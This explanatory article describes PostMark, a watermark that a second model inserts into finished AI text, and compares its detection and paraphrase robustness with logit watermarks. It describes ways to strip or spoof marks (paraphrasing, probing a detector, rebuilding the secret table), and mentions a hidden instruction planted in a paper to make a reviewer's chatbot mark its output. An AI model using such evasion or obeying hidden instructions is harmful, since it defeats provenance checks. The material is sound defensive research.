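# PostMark: a watermark added to AI-written text after generation

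## Why would anyone want a watermark that does not need the model's logits?

PostMark is a method for marking text that a language model has written, so that a program with a secret key can recognise it later. Chang, Krishna and colleagues introduced it in *POSTMARK* (EMNLP 2024). Once the text is finished, a second language model rewrites it to include certain words, and a detector later checks for those words. Most other methods add the watermark while the model is still writing, using its logits, which are the scores it gives every possible next token (a word or piece of one). Companies that sell access to large models are reluctant to share those scores, so outsiders can't use the usual methods.

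A text watermark is a pattern in word choice that readers do not notice but a program can measure. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) wanted one to defend against fake news, election bots and cheating on coursework, and to keep machine-written text out of the training data of later models.

Style detectors such as Pangram have no key and guess authorship from habits of phrasing. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), for example, mentions that AI models often use the word "quietly". Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, note that such detectors do poorly on kinds of text missing from their training data and may falsely flag non-native speakers more often. The differences between human and AI writing may also shrink as models improve. A watermark does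 not depend on those differences, because someone adds a detectable pattern on purpose. But it covers only text from a model whose operator or user added it. If Anthropic's detector finds no watermark, a person or another company's model may have written the text.

### The green-list watermark, step by step

Later papers call the watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues KGW, and it is a standard point of comparison, including for PostMark. For every new token, the software that runs the model does the following:

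1. It feeds the previous token to a hash function, a fixed recipe that turns any input into a scrambled number, and uses that number to start a random number generator.
2. With this generator it splits the vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list that holds a share γ of the tokens and a red list that holds the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token from them.

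Step 4 makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit, so adding δ to a green token's logit multiplies its odds against any red token by $e^\delta$, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. If "grey" and "overcast" start out equally likely and only "grey" is green, the split goes from 50/50 to about 88/12. The lists change with the previous token, so "overcast" may be favoured elsewhere.

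Detection does not need the model. Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild the lists for each position and count the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green with frequency γ. With G green tokens out of T, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

which is the surplus of green tokens divided by the standard deviation of that count under pure chance. Take 65 green tokens out of 100 with γ = 0.5. Chance predicts 50, the surplus is 15, the standard deviation is 5, and z = 3. Unmarked text reaches that score roughly once or twice in a thousand texts. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, use the same case and put the probability at about one in a thousand. Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer to wait for z above 4, which chance produces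 about three times in 100,000.

These probabilities assume that each token is independently green or red, but real text repeats phrases. A phrase that recurs ten times gets the same green or red label each time, so detectors usually count it only once. Fernandez and colleagues thought this was not enough, because some phrases are common throughout the language. They tried 50 keys for each set-up, kept the one whose scores on unmarked text came closest to theory, and then checked the false alarms on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

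Two watermarks related to KGW are often compared with PostMark. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) proposes Unigram, which uses the same green list at every position. This makes the watermark harder to remove by editing but easier for an attacker to learn. Scott Aaronson and a colleague proposed EXP in 2022. It leaves the logits unchanged and alters how tokens are sampled, favouring those that are probable and also have a high keyed pseudorandom score.

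### Scoring a detector

To turn a score such as z into a verdict, someone must pick a threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of marked texts that it flags. Suppose there are 500 texts of each kind. If 5 unmarked texts and 480 marked texts score above the threshold, the FPR is 1% and the TPR is 96%. Chang and colleagues use the TPR at 1% FPR as their main measure. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive target.

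The other common measure, ROC-AUC, doesn't need a threshold. It is the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, so random guessing gives 50%. Suppose two marked texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unmarked texts score 0.5 and 0.1. The marked text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one marked and one unmarked text, so the ROC-AUC is 75%.

A detector can have a high ROC-AUC and still be useless. If 2% of unmarked texts score above every marked text and the other 98% score below every marked text, the ROC-AUC is 98%. But the TPR at 1% FPR is zero, because any threshold low enough to catch a marked text also flags that 2% of unmarked texts.

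When marked text is rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million documents, of which one in a thousand is marked. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 900 marked documents and 999 unmarked ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

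### Low entropy leaves little room

The 88/12 split above depended on two words being equally good. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which is nearly always followed by "Obama". If the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9% and the word happens to be red, a δ of 2 only lowers it to about 99.3%. The model almost always still writes "Obama", which preserves the quality of the text but adds nothing to the watermark.

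Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. It is 0 bits when the next token is certain, 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and 3 bits when eight are. In a test on about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected the watermark in 98.4% at the z = 4 threshold. All the misses were in the quarter of passages with the lowest entropy.

Chat models tend to have low entropy. Chang and colleagues measured an average of 3.6 bits per token for Llama-3-8B, a plain text-predicting model, when it continued Wikipedia passages. The instruction-following version averaged 1.6 bits, and Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 1.1 when answering questions. These averages are equivalent to choosing among about twelve, three and two equally likely tokens. Dathathri and colleagues attribute low entropy to model size, since larger models tend to be more certain, and to training on human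 feedback, which can narrow the choice further.

Longer texts can make up for low entropy, but they have to be much longer. In *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2024) prove a lower bound on ROC-AUC for a simple version of their own watermark. The bound depends on the number of tokens times the square of the average entropy, so if the entropy is halved, the text must be four times as long for the same guarantee. With KGW, it is also possible to raise δ, but this pushes the model towards words it would otherwise have avoided.

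### Who can add such a mark, and who does

Step 3 of KGW happens between the model's computation and the draw, once for every token. A customer who uses the model through an API (a paid connection that takes a prompt and returns text) cannot intervene at that point. The customer has black-box access, which means they see the output but not the logits or the model's weights. Chang and colleagues attribute this secrecy to the fear of distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model to imitate the original. Security is another reason. Bahri and Wieting cite 2024 work in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues stole parts of a production model through an API that exposed logits.

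So the providers have to add the watermark themselves, and for a long time few besides Google did. Google's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues describe, marks Gemini's output by running a small keyed tournament among candidate tokens each time the model samples a token. Before settling on it, Google compared user feedback on nearly 20 million live responses and found no loss of quality.

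Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, blame the slow uptake of watermarks on incentives. They cite competitive risk, disputes over who controls the detection tools, and problems of attribution, and they think a provider gains little from a watermark whose only purpose is to catch misuse. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) adds that employees whose text would carry the mark have reason to resist it if they expect their employer to use it for surveillance. The paper proposes using watermarks to monitor how much synthetic text is in circulation, without trying to identify individuals.

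Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has since introduced a requirement that providers of systems that generate synthetic content mark the output in a machine-readable form, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). *AI Act* (Jonniaux, 2026) gives December 2, 2026 as the date from which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude must all comply. Anthropic chose a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide. OpenAI built a system named textGrain. According to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), it covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and API customers anywhere can opt in.

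This weakens the case for a watermark that outsiders can add, but much of it still holds. Anthropic's mark can show that Claude was probably involved in a text, but by design it cannot show which customer's product the text came from. The provider also keeps the key, so outsiders can check a text only on the provider's terms. Anthropic promised a detection service in August 2026, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* starts with access for researchers. A company that sells medical or financial advice written by someone else's model may well want its own mark and detector. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had this kind of user in mind in *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models*.

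### Working without the provider's logits

There are at least five ways to do it.

- Yang and colleagues swap synonyms. They hash each word together with the word before it into a 0 or a 1, then replace words that give 0 with synonyms that give 1, until the text has clearly more ones than the half that chance predicts.
- Bahri and Wieting ask the model for several continuations, score each with a secret key, keep the highest, and carry on from there.
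- Liu and colleagues favour instructions in the prompt. A conference organiser hides a watermarking instruction inside a submitted paper, and a reviewer who pastes the paper into a chatbot gets back a marked review.
- Fernandez and colleagues study watermarked rephrasing: a model that one controls paraphrases the finished text and applies a logit watermark as it writes.
- PostMark has a language model work new words into the finished text, words that depend on what the text is about.

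Low entropy is still a problem for some of these methods. Bahri and Wieting's method has nothing to choose between if a model gives the same answer ten times. Rephrasing depends instead on the paraphraser's entropy, which may be higher or lower than the original model's. Synonym swaps and word insertion do not depend on the original model's entropy, but the text can still limit which edits are possible. Yang and colleagues, for instance, leave names, prepositions and conjunctions alone because a substitute would be wrong or would read badly. Editing a finished text can also leave artefacts that a reader notices, a risk that Dathathri and colleagues raise against edit-based watermarks generally.

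A synonym mark depends on pairs of neighbouring words, which a paraphrase breaks up, whereas PostMark ties its words to the meaning of the whole text. It represents that meaning with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model produces from a word or a text so that similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both lists, treated as arrows in space. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. If "dog" were (3, 4) and "puppy" were (4, 3), the products would add up to 24, both arrows would have length 5, and the similarity would be 24/25 = 0.96. If "invoice" were (4, −3), its similarity to "dog" would be 0. Chang and colleagues built PostMark on the expectation that a paraphrase, which changes many of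 the words in a text, would leave its embedding almost unchanged.

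## How does PostMark choose, insert and detect its words?

PostMark has three parts. The Embedder is a model that turns a word or a text into an embedding. SecTable is a secret table that pairs each of 3,266 words with an embedding. The Inserter is a language model that rewrites a text to include the words PostMark chooses. To mark a text, PostMark embeds it, finds the words in SecTable with the nearest embeddings, and passes some of them to the Inserter. To check a text for the watermark, the detector embeds it, selects words from SecTable in the same way, and counts how many appear in the text.

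In their main tests, Chang and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large as the Embedder and GPT-4o as the Inserter. Other models can replace both, and a version built from open-weight models did nearly as well. But the detector must use the same Embedder that marked the text, because two embedding models produce unrelated numbers for the same passage. If OpenAI withdrew its embedding model, nobody could still check the texts marked with it.

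### The secret table

The words in SecTable come from WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. Chang and colleagues kept the lowercase nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that occur in it at least 1,000 times. This excludes names, rare words, and function words such as "of", which would make odd insertions.

PostMark then randomly assigns each word the embedding of a different 250-word passage from RedPajama, an open dataset for training language models. If "harbour" gets the embedding of a passage about tax law, PostMark considers "harbour" for texts that resemble that passage, even if they have nothing to do with ships.

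This random pairing is the watermark's secret key. Anyone can pay to compute a text's embedding with the Embedder, but they need the table to know which words go with it. Even an attacker who had all the words and all the passages would face 3,266! possible pairings, a number with about 10,000 digits.

Chang and colleagues had two reasons not to simply give each word its own embedding. First, anyone with the same Embedder could rebuild the resulting table. Second, the words nearest to a text would be about its topic, so even an unmarked text would already contain many of them and score high. This version of PostMark worked less well in their experiments.

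An attacker may not need the whole table, though. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Unigram, the watermark with one fixed green list. The attacker submits a text like "apple apple apple" to a public detector, and if the detector flags it, "apple" is on the green list. This would not work directly on PostMark, because a text made of one repeated word can match only the few listed words that mean almost the same thing. But someone with many marked texts could look for words that keep appearing in texts with similar embeddings, and use them to work out parts of the table. Chang and colleagues tested only paraphrasing attacks, so the number of texts this would take is unknown.

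Some words would be easier to find than others because PostMark chooses them more often. In 500 texts by GPT-4, it chose most words for fewer than 5% of the texts, but two words for more than 20%. If it chose all the words equally often, it would choose each for less than 1% of texts of that length. The choice is uneven because a few embeddings are fairly close to many others. Chang and colleagues think choosing the passages more carefully would reduce the problem.

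### Choosing and inserting the words

PostMark marks a text in four steps:

1. It multiplies the text's word count by the insertion ratio r to get k, the number of words to insert. The main tests used r = 12%, a setting called PostMark@12.
2. It embeds the text, computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and every entry in SecTable, and keeps the k′ words with the most similar entries. k′ is larger than k.
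3. It compares the text's embedding with these words' own embeddings, the ones that reflect what they mean, and keeps the k most similar words.
4. It gives the words to the Inserter, which rewrites the text.

Step 3 is needed because a random table produces some absurd candidates, such as "hotel" in the paper's example of a text that has nothing to do with hotels. The size of k′ affects both style and secrecy. If k′ equalled k, step 3 would remove nothing and the Inserter would have to work in every absurd word. If k′ covered the whole table, the secret pairing would have no effect, and anyone with the Embedder and the vocabulary could work out the list.

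Here is an invented example. A 250-word article describes a fishing village, so at r = 12% PostMark needs 30 words. Suppose k′ is 90. Four of the words in the table might fare like this:

| Word | Similarity of its SecTable entry to the article | Similarity of its own embedding to the article | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| coastal | 0.41 | 0.45 | on the list |
| repair | 0.38 | 0.33 | on the list |
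| orchestra | 0.43 | 0.12 | out at step 3 |
| boat | 0.09 | 0.52 | out at step 2 |

"Boat" fits the article best, but its secret entry is too far away for it to become a candidate. "Orchestra" is a candidate because its secret entry is the closest, but its meaning doesn't fit.

In step 4, GPT-4o receives instructions to include every word, spread the words evenly, keep the text coherent and factual, and add as little length as possible. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o inserted more of the words when they split a long list into groups of ten, so the article about the village goes through three rounds. Some insertions are simple swaps, such as "quit the opera" becoming "resign from the opera" in one of their texts. Others need a new clause or sentence, so the marked article might be 400 words long.

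### Detecting the words

The detector has only the suspect text. It embeds that text, builds a word list L in the same way as before, and computes the presence score:

$$p = \frac{|\{w \in L : \text{some word } w' \text{ in the text has } \mathrm{sim}(w', w) \geq 0.7\}|}{|L|}$$

This is the share of the listed words that appear in the text, either exactly or as a near-synonym. Near-synonyms count because someone who paraphrases the article may change "repair" to "mend", which an exact search would miss.

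Chang and colleagues measure the similarity of two words with PARAGRAM, a set of word embeddings from 2015, rather than with the Embedder. They compared several models on 174 sets, each containing a word, a synonym and an unrelated word. PARAGRAM gave the synonyms an average similarity of 0.65 and the unrelated words 0.02. OpenAI's embedding model did about as well on synonyms, with 0.64, but gave unrelated words 0.30, which makes false matches more likely. Even PARAGRAM's average for synonyms is below the 0.7 cut-off, so many ordinary synonyms will not count as matches.

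Suppose the detector also lists 30 words for the invented article. The insertions have shifted the embedding a little, so the new list has 24 of the original 30 words and six others. The Inserter failed to insert one of the 24, but one of the six happens to be in the text anyway. That makes 24 matches out of 30, so p = 0.8.

When someone submits the original article, without the watermark, the detector gets the same 30 words that PostMark chose, because it starts from the same embedding. If the article already contained six of them, p = 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 separates the marked and unmarked versions. The detector would still catch a paraphrase of the marked article that lost eight of the 24 matches, with p = 0.53, but not one that lost ten.

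The assumption that the detector lists 30 words may be wrong. The paper does not give the length of the list at detection, and neither does the README in Chang and colleagues' code release. The README's example command for detection sets the 0.7 cut-off but no insertion ratio. If the detector takes 12% of the words in the suspect text, the 400-word version gets a list of 48. The Inserter had only 30 words to insert, so p could not go above 0.63 unless some of the other 18 were in the text by chance. That would not necessarily hurt detection, which depends on the gap in p between marked and unmarked texts and not on the size of p alone.

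### Does the detector get the same list?

PostMark depends on the embedding staying nearly the same after the Inserter rewrites the text. Chang and colleagues checked this on 500 pairs of texts for each of four models, at r = 12%. The average cosine similarity between the original and marked texts was between 0.94 and 0.95, compared with 0.30 for unrelated words under the same embedding model.

When the embedding shifts slightly, words whose entries are very close to the text stay on the list, but words near the cut-off can be replaced by others. A similarity of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that 95% of the list stays the same. The detection rates are better evidence that the list doesn't change much. Before any paraphrasing, the detector caught between 96% and 99.7% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, depending on the model and dataset, which would be unlikely if it were checking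 for a very different set of words.

An, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, make the same assumption for their own watermark, which derives a green list from the meaning of a whole text. They also show a drawback of embeddings that barely change when a text is edited. They marked texts with PostMark at r = 6%, then had a language model reverse each text's sentiment by changing a limited number of words. The ROC-AUC fell only from almost 100% to between 94% and 96%, and adding hate speech lowered it by less than half a percentage point. They point out that standard embedding models are not very sensitive to such edits. Someone could therefore reverse the meaning of a marked text or add abuse to it, and the detector would probably still attribute it to whoever marked the original.

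### Setting the threshold

Kirchenbauer and colleagues can compute their watermark's false positive rate without looking at any unmarked text, because they know what share of tokens should be green by chance. PostMark has no such known share, because the number of listed words that appear in an unmarked text depends on the text's topic and vocabulary and on how loosely the detector matches words.

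Chang and colleagues therefore set the threshold by experiment, at the point where the detector flags 1% of unmarked texts. They don't say which unmarked texts they used. Their released output files contain the model's original of each text, the marked version, and a paraphrase of the marked version. The originals are the only unmarked texts there, so the researchers probably used those.

If so, there are two reasons to be careful with the 1% figure. One is that each test used only 500 texts, so the threshold depends on the five or six highest-scoring ones. By chance alone, the real false positive rate on similar texts could easily be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.3%. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which tests a watermark built into the model itself, mentions the same problem with thresholds based on about 1,000 texts per source.

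The other reason is that the detector will also be run on texts the model did not write. *WoE Wrote It?* found that the model's own unmarked output was the least likely to be wrongly flagged. A threshold strict enough for every source, including human writing, flagged on average 0.0% of one model's unmarked texts and 0.3% of another's. A threshold based only on a model's own output might therefore be too lenient for human writing, though PostMark works differently and may not have this weakness.

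A later test, in *In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), did use human writing. It compared 500 texts marked by PostMark with 500 human answers to questions from a Reddit forum. At a 1% false positive rate, and with no attempt to remove the watermark, the detector caught 63.8% of the marked texts with GPT-4o-mini and 80.2% with o3-mini. Chang and colleagues had caught at least 96% on questions from the same forum. The two tests also used different models and may have handled text length differently, so the human texts may not explain the gap. Still, anyone using PostMark should set the threshold on the kind of text they expect to check, because the published detection rates may not carry over.

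It should be possible to compute a false positive rate for PostMark too. The detector could score a suspect text with the real table and then with 999 fake tables, each pairing the same words and passages at random. An unmarked text is unrelated to the real pairing, so the real table should give the single highest score at most about one time in a thousand. Chang and colleagues did not try this method, which would require the detector to embed the text only once.

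### Time and cost

PostMark takes about twice as long as KGW. Chang and colleagues timed both on ten texts of about 280 tokens by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, counting the time Llama took to write them. PostMark@12 averaged 36.6 seconds per text and KGW 17.5. Much of the difference comes from inserting the words ten at a time. When the Inserter got the whole list at once, the average fell to 25.3 seconds, so PostMark would be considerably faster with a model that could reliably insert 30 words at once. Inserting half as many words, at r = 6%, took 29.2 seconds. Detection doesn't use the Inserter and needs only an embedding and some comparisons.

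The paper puts the cost of PostMark@12 at about $1.2 per 100 tokens, but this must be a mistake. Its own total of $18.5 for 500 texts of around 300 tokens works out to 3.7 cents per text, or about 1.2 cents per 100 tokens. At those 2024 prices, marking a million such texts would cost about $37,000.

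## How well does the mark survive paraphrasing, compared with logit watermarks?

In the 2024 tests by Chang and colleagues, PostMark's detector still caught between 46% and 73% of marked texts after one paraphrase. Of the logit watermarks, KGW did worse than PostMark in six of the seven settings compared, and Unigram did worse in four. PostMark led on every instruction-tuned model, the kind that chatbots use. On models trained only to predict text, at least one logit watermark always beat it.

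### The 2024 experiment

Chang and colleagues compared PostMark@12 with eight other watermarks. Four were KGW, Unigram, EXP and the synonym method of Yang and colleagues. The other four were EXP-Edit, a version of EXP whose detector tolerates added and missing words; SIR, which adjusts the logits according to the meaning of the text so far; and SemStamp and k-SemStamp, which mark whole sentences. With these last two, the model generates candidates for each next sentence until one has an embedding in a region the secret key allows.

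Five models wrote the texts. Llama-3-8B and OPT-1.3B are trained only to predict text, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-4 are also tuned to follow instructions. The prompts came from three datasets. For OpenGen, the models continued two-sentence openings from Wikipedia. For LFQA, they wrote long answers to questions from a Reddit forum. RealNews, a set of news articles, was used only with OPT-1.3B. Each combination of model and dataset used had 500 texts.

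GPT-3.5-Turbo then paraphrased every marked text one sentence at a time, with the preceding sentences as context. Chang and colleagues chose this method because the SemStamp researchers had used it and because GPT-3.5-Turbo often dropped important content when rewriting a whole text at once.

The PostMark researchers also tried to give the other watermarks a fair chance. They ran KGW with half the vocabulary on the green list (γ = 0.5) and with δ = 4 instead of the usual 2, because earlier work had found that this setting survives paraphrasing better. Raising δ to 4 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 55 instead of 7.4. They used the same settings for Unigram. When its original code detected fewer than 70% of marked texts even before paraphrasing, they switched to another implementation, which detected nearly all of them.

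The table gives the percentage of marked texts that each detector caught after paraphrasing, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model and dataset | Entropy (bits per token) | PostMark@12 | KGW | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, OpenGen | 3.6 | 63.5 | 74.8 | 93.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, LFQA | 3.5 | 72.5 | 25.6 | 79.6 |
| OPT-1.3B, RealNews | 3.6 | 67.2 | 40.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, OpenGen | 1.6 | 46.4 | 21.6 | 41.4 |
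| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LFQA | 1.3 | 65.7 | 19.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, OpenGen | 1.4 | 69.2 | 16.0 | 56.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, LFQA | 1.1 | 56.4 | 23.6 | 41.2 |

Before paraphrasing, KGW and Unigram did about as well as PostMark, except that KGW detected only 85.8% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's LFQA answers. So almost all the differences in the table come from paraphrasing.

PostMark beats Unigram by 5 to 34 points on the instruction-tuned models. With 500 texts per setting, the 5-point gap could easily be chance, but the other three gaps are too large to be chance. EXP and EXP-Edit had detection rates of 5% or less on these models.

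Chang and colleagues discuss two exceptions to PostMark's lead. Unigram did better on Llama-3-8B, and EXP did better on OPT-1.3B, with 80.7%. Their table shows three more. KGW and EXP-Edit (73.3%) also beat PostMark on Llama-3-8B with OpenGen, and Unigram beat it on OPT-1.3B.

### Why the type of model matters so much

A logit watermark produces fewer green tokens when the model has low entropy, which may not matter until someone edits the text. Suppose KGW marks two 250-token texts, each of which would have 125 green tokens by chance. The high-entropy text has 200 green tokens and the low-entropy text has 163, for z-scores of 9.5 and 4.8. Both are well above 2.3, the threshold for 1% false positives. If a paraphrase then removes two thirds of each text's surplus over 125, the scores fall to 3.2 and 1.6, and the detector misses the low-entropy text.

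PostMark doesn't have this problem, because the number of words it inserts depends only on the length of the text. The average detection rate after paraphrasing was lower in the four instruction-tuned settings than in the two Llama-3-8B settings for all three methods. It fell from 50% to 20% for KGW, from 87% to 43% for Unigram, and from 68% to 59% for PostMark.

But entropy can't be the whole explanation. KGW's rate on Llama-3-8B was 74.8% with OpenGen and 25.6% with LFQA, although the entropy differed by only 0.1 bits. On Mistral, KGW did better with the lower-entropy dataset. PostMark's rates on the instruction-tuned models vary by more than 20 points, and the lowest is in the setting with the highest entropy. Something about the texts must matter too, but Chang and colleagues did not investigate what.

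Unigram beat KGW in all seven settings, as one would expect, since editing does less damage to a watermark with a fixed green list.

### GPT-4 and the open-weight version

PostMark was meant for closed models such as GPT-4. After paraphrasing, its detector caught 59.4% of GPT-4's marked texts on OpenGen and 65% on LFQA. The only method available for comparison, the synonym watermark of Yang and colleagues, caught 99% of the same texts before paraphrasing but 1.4% and 0.4% afterward. A detector that flags 1% of unmarked texts would catch about 1% of marked ones by guessing, so the synonym watermark was no longer useful.

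Chang and colleagues could also have added a logit watermark to GPT-4's texts by having a watermarked model rephrase them, but they did not try this. Liu and colleagues applied KGW and Unigram by rephrasing in their April 2025 spoofing study, and PostMark had a higher ROC-AUC than both after paraphrasing.

Chang and colleagues also built a version of PostMark from open-weight models, with Nomic-Embed as the Embedder and Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the Inserter. It detected the watermark in 100% of GPT-4's OpenGen texts before paraphrasing and 52.1% after, compared with 99.4% and 59.4% for the version built on OpenAI's models.

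### Limits of the comparison

PostMark adds text, so its marked texts were usually much longer than those of the other methods when GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them. Longer texts give its detector more evidence. For KGW, z grows with the square root of the length, so a text 70% longer has a z about 30% higher. In the example above, that would raise the low-entropy text's z from 1.6 to 2.1, which is still too low. Length can't explain PostMark's lead on Mistral with OpenGen, where KGW's texts were slightly longer but its detector caught 16%, compared with PostMark's 69.2%. Length probably accounts for some of PostMark's advantage, but not most of it.

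The comparison with the sentence-level watermarks is weaker evidence, because Chang and colleagues could not get the code for SemStamp, k-SemStamp or SIR to run. Instead, they applied PostMark to OPT-1.3B texts that the SemStamp researchers had provided, and compared the result with those researchers' published rates. After paraphrasing, PostMark's detection rate was 67.2%, compared with 55.5% for k-SemStamp, 33.9% for SemStamp and 24.7% for SIR. The paraphrasing prompt also differed slightly, because Chang and colleagues had added some instructions.

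All the results also depend on one paraphraser that works sentence by sentence and keeps the sentences in order. Keeping the order helps SemStamp, whose detector checks each sentence against the one before. SemStamp's creators named whole-text paraphrasing as the limit of their results, according to *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026). PostMark's detector ignores word order, so reordering alone should do it little harm. But a model that rewrites a whole text may also condense it, which could remove some of the inserted words.

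A false positive rate of 1% is convenient for comparing methods but far too high for accusing a person. A university that checked 20,000 essays written without AI would flag about 200. A stricter threshold would catch fewer paraphrased texts. Chang and colleagues do not report how many fewer, and 500 unmarked texts would be too few to measure it. Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026), in *AutoMark*, advise against using any watermark as the only evidence in a high-stakes decision.

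### PostMark in a later test

PostMark did considerably worse in the *In-Context Watermarks* experiments by Liu and colleagues, which used human answers as the unmarked texts. Every text in these tests had 300 words, so the marked texts were no longer than the unmarked ones. Besides a paraphrase by ChatGPT, the researchers tried replacing 30% of the words with synonyms and deleting 30% at random. The detection rates at 1% false positives were:

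| Watermark | Unaltered | Synonyms | Deletion | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostMark with GPT-4o-mini | 63.8 | 51.0 | 24.4 | 12.0 |
| PostMark with o3-mini | 80.2 | 72.2 | 55.8 | 35.6 |
| Synonym method of Yang and colleagues | 99.2 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 1.6 |

Replacing words with synonyms hurt PostMark the least, as expected for a detector that accepts near-synonyms. Random deletion hurt PostMark more than it hurt the synonym method. PostMark still did better than the synonym method after a paraphrase, but 12% and 35.6% are far below the 65% that Chang and colleagues measured for GPT-4 on questions from the same forum.

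Part of the gap existed before paraphrasing, but paraphrasing also removed a larger share of detections. With o3-mini, the detector kept 44% of its original detections, compared with 65% in the GPT-4 test.

The o3-mini result looks better on more lenient measures. After the paraphrase, PostMark's ROC-AUC was still 84%, and its detection rate at a 10% false positive rate was 68%.

Liu and colleagues compared PostMark with their own prompt-based watermarks. With o3-mini, three of these survived the paraphrase to some extent. The one that asks for sentences whose first letters follow a secret string scored 53.4%, and the one that asks for words from a secret list scored 43.4%, both better than PostMark. The third, which favours words that begin with certain letters, scored 21.8%. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the word list did best, at 18.8%. The experiment didn't include KGW or Unigram, so it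 doesn't show how PostMark compares with them.

### Tests of other watermarks in 2026

Three studies from 2026 measured how newer watermarks survive paraphrasing. PostMark was not among the methods in any of them.

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *AliMark*, used two small models, OPT-1.3B and Qwen3-1.7B, and several paraphrasers. SemStamp's detector caught 46% to 66% of marked texts after Pegasus paraphrased them sentence by sentence, but only 6% to 17% after GPT-3.5 rewrote them as whole texts. They traced the drop to sentences that GPT-3.5 had split or merged. Their own watermark, AliMark, spreads a secret string of bits over a text's sentences, and its detector looks for the best match even if some sentences are missing or merged. It caught 29% to 60% after the same GPT-3.5 paraphrases.

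*SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes each sentence's mark depend only on that sentence's own meaning, so the order of sentences no longer matters. When GPT-4.1-mini rewrote whole passages, the detector caught 78% to 93% of them after a normal rewrite and 73% to 90% after a more thorough one. Generating the marked text takes extra computation, since the model generates about 47 tokens for every token it keeps.

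Gloaguen and colleagues had AI agents invent new logit watermarks and compared two of them with existing ones on answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. After DeepSeek-V4 Flash paraphrased the English answers, the detector for one of the new watermarks, ConcordMark, caught 82% of Llama's and 83% of Qwen's with the help of a language model, and 75% and 74% without it. These are the worst results from five keys.

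These rates look better than PostMark's, but the same watermark can score very differently across studies. The table below adds *PMark* (2025), which introduced another sentence-level watermark, whose name is easily confused with PostMark's. All figures are detection rates after paraphrasing, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Study | Paraphraser | KGW | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PMark*, OPT-1.3B | a GPT model | 0.6 on BookSum, 51.4 on C4 | not listed |
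| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 3.4 |
| Huo and colleagues, normal rewrite | GPT-4.1-mini | 56 to 78 | 24 to 44 |
| Huo and colleagues, thorough rewrite | GPT-4.1-mini | 27 to 46 | 10 to 25 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, English | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | not tested | 68 to 71 |

KGW on OPT-1.3B texts from the C4 dataset scored 51.4% in one study and 0.2% in another. SynthID-Text's scores range from 0% to 71%. With this much variation, a score of 80% or 90% for SAMark or ConcordMark, compared with 65% for PostMark, doesn't show that either survives paraphrasing better. Only a side-by-side test could settle that.

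PostMark's lead over the logit watermarks of 2024 may not hold against current ones. In the 2024 tests by Chang and colleagues, EXP's detector caught at most 5% of paraphrased texts by instruction-tuned models. In the 2026 tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, a version of the same watermark had detection rates of 57% and 61%, though the conditions differed.

### Alterations that Chang and colleagues did not test

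Chang and colleagues did not test PostMark against repeated paraphrasing, translation, or the pasting of marked text into a longer human document. They expected it to do worse under repeated paraphrasing and pasting, as other watermarks do.

Pasting marked text into a longer document is likely to be a problem because the detector embeds the whole document. If a 300-word marked passage sits inside a 3,000-word human-written report, the embedding mostly reflects the report. The detector then checks for words that suit the report, and PostMark will have inserted few of those into the passage. The detector could instead check the report in ten pieces, but each piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If false alarms were independent across pieces, a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked pieces would flag almost 10% of unmarked reports.

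## How much does PostMark harm the text, and do logit watermarks harm it less?

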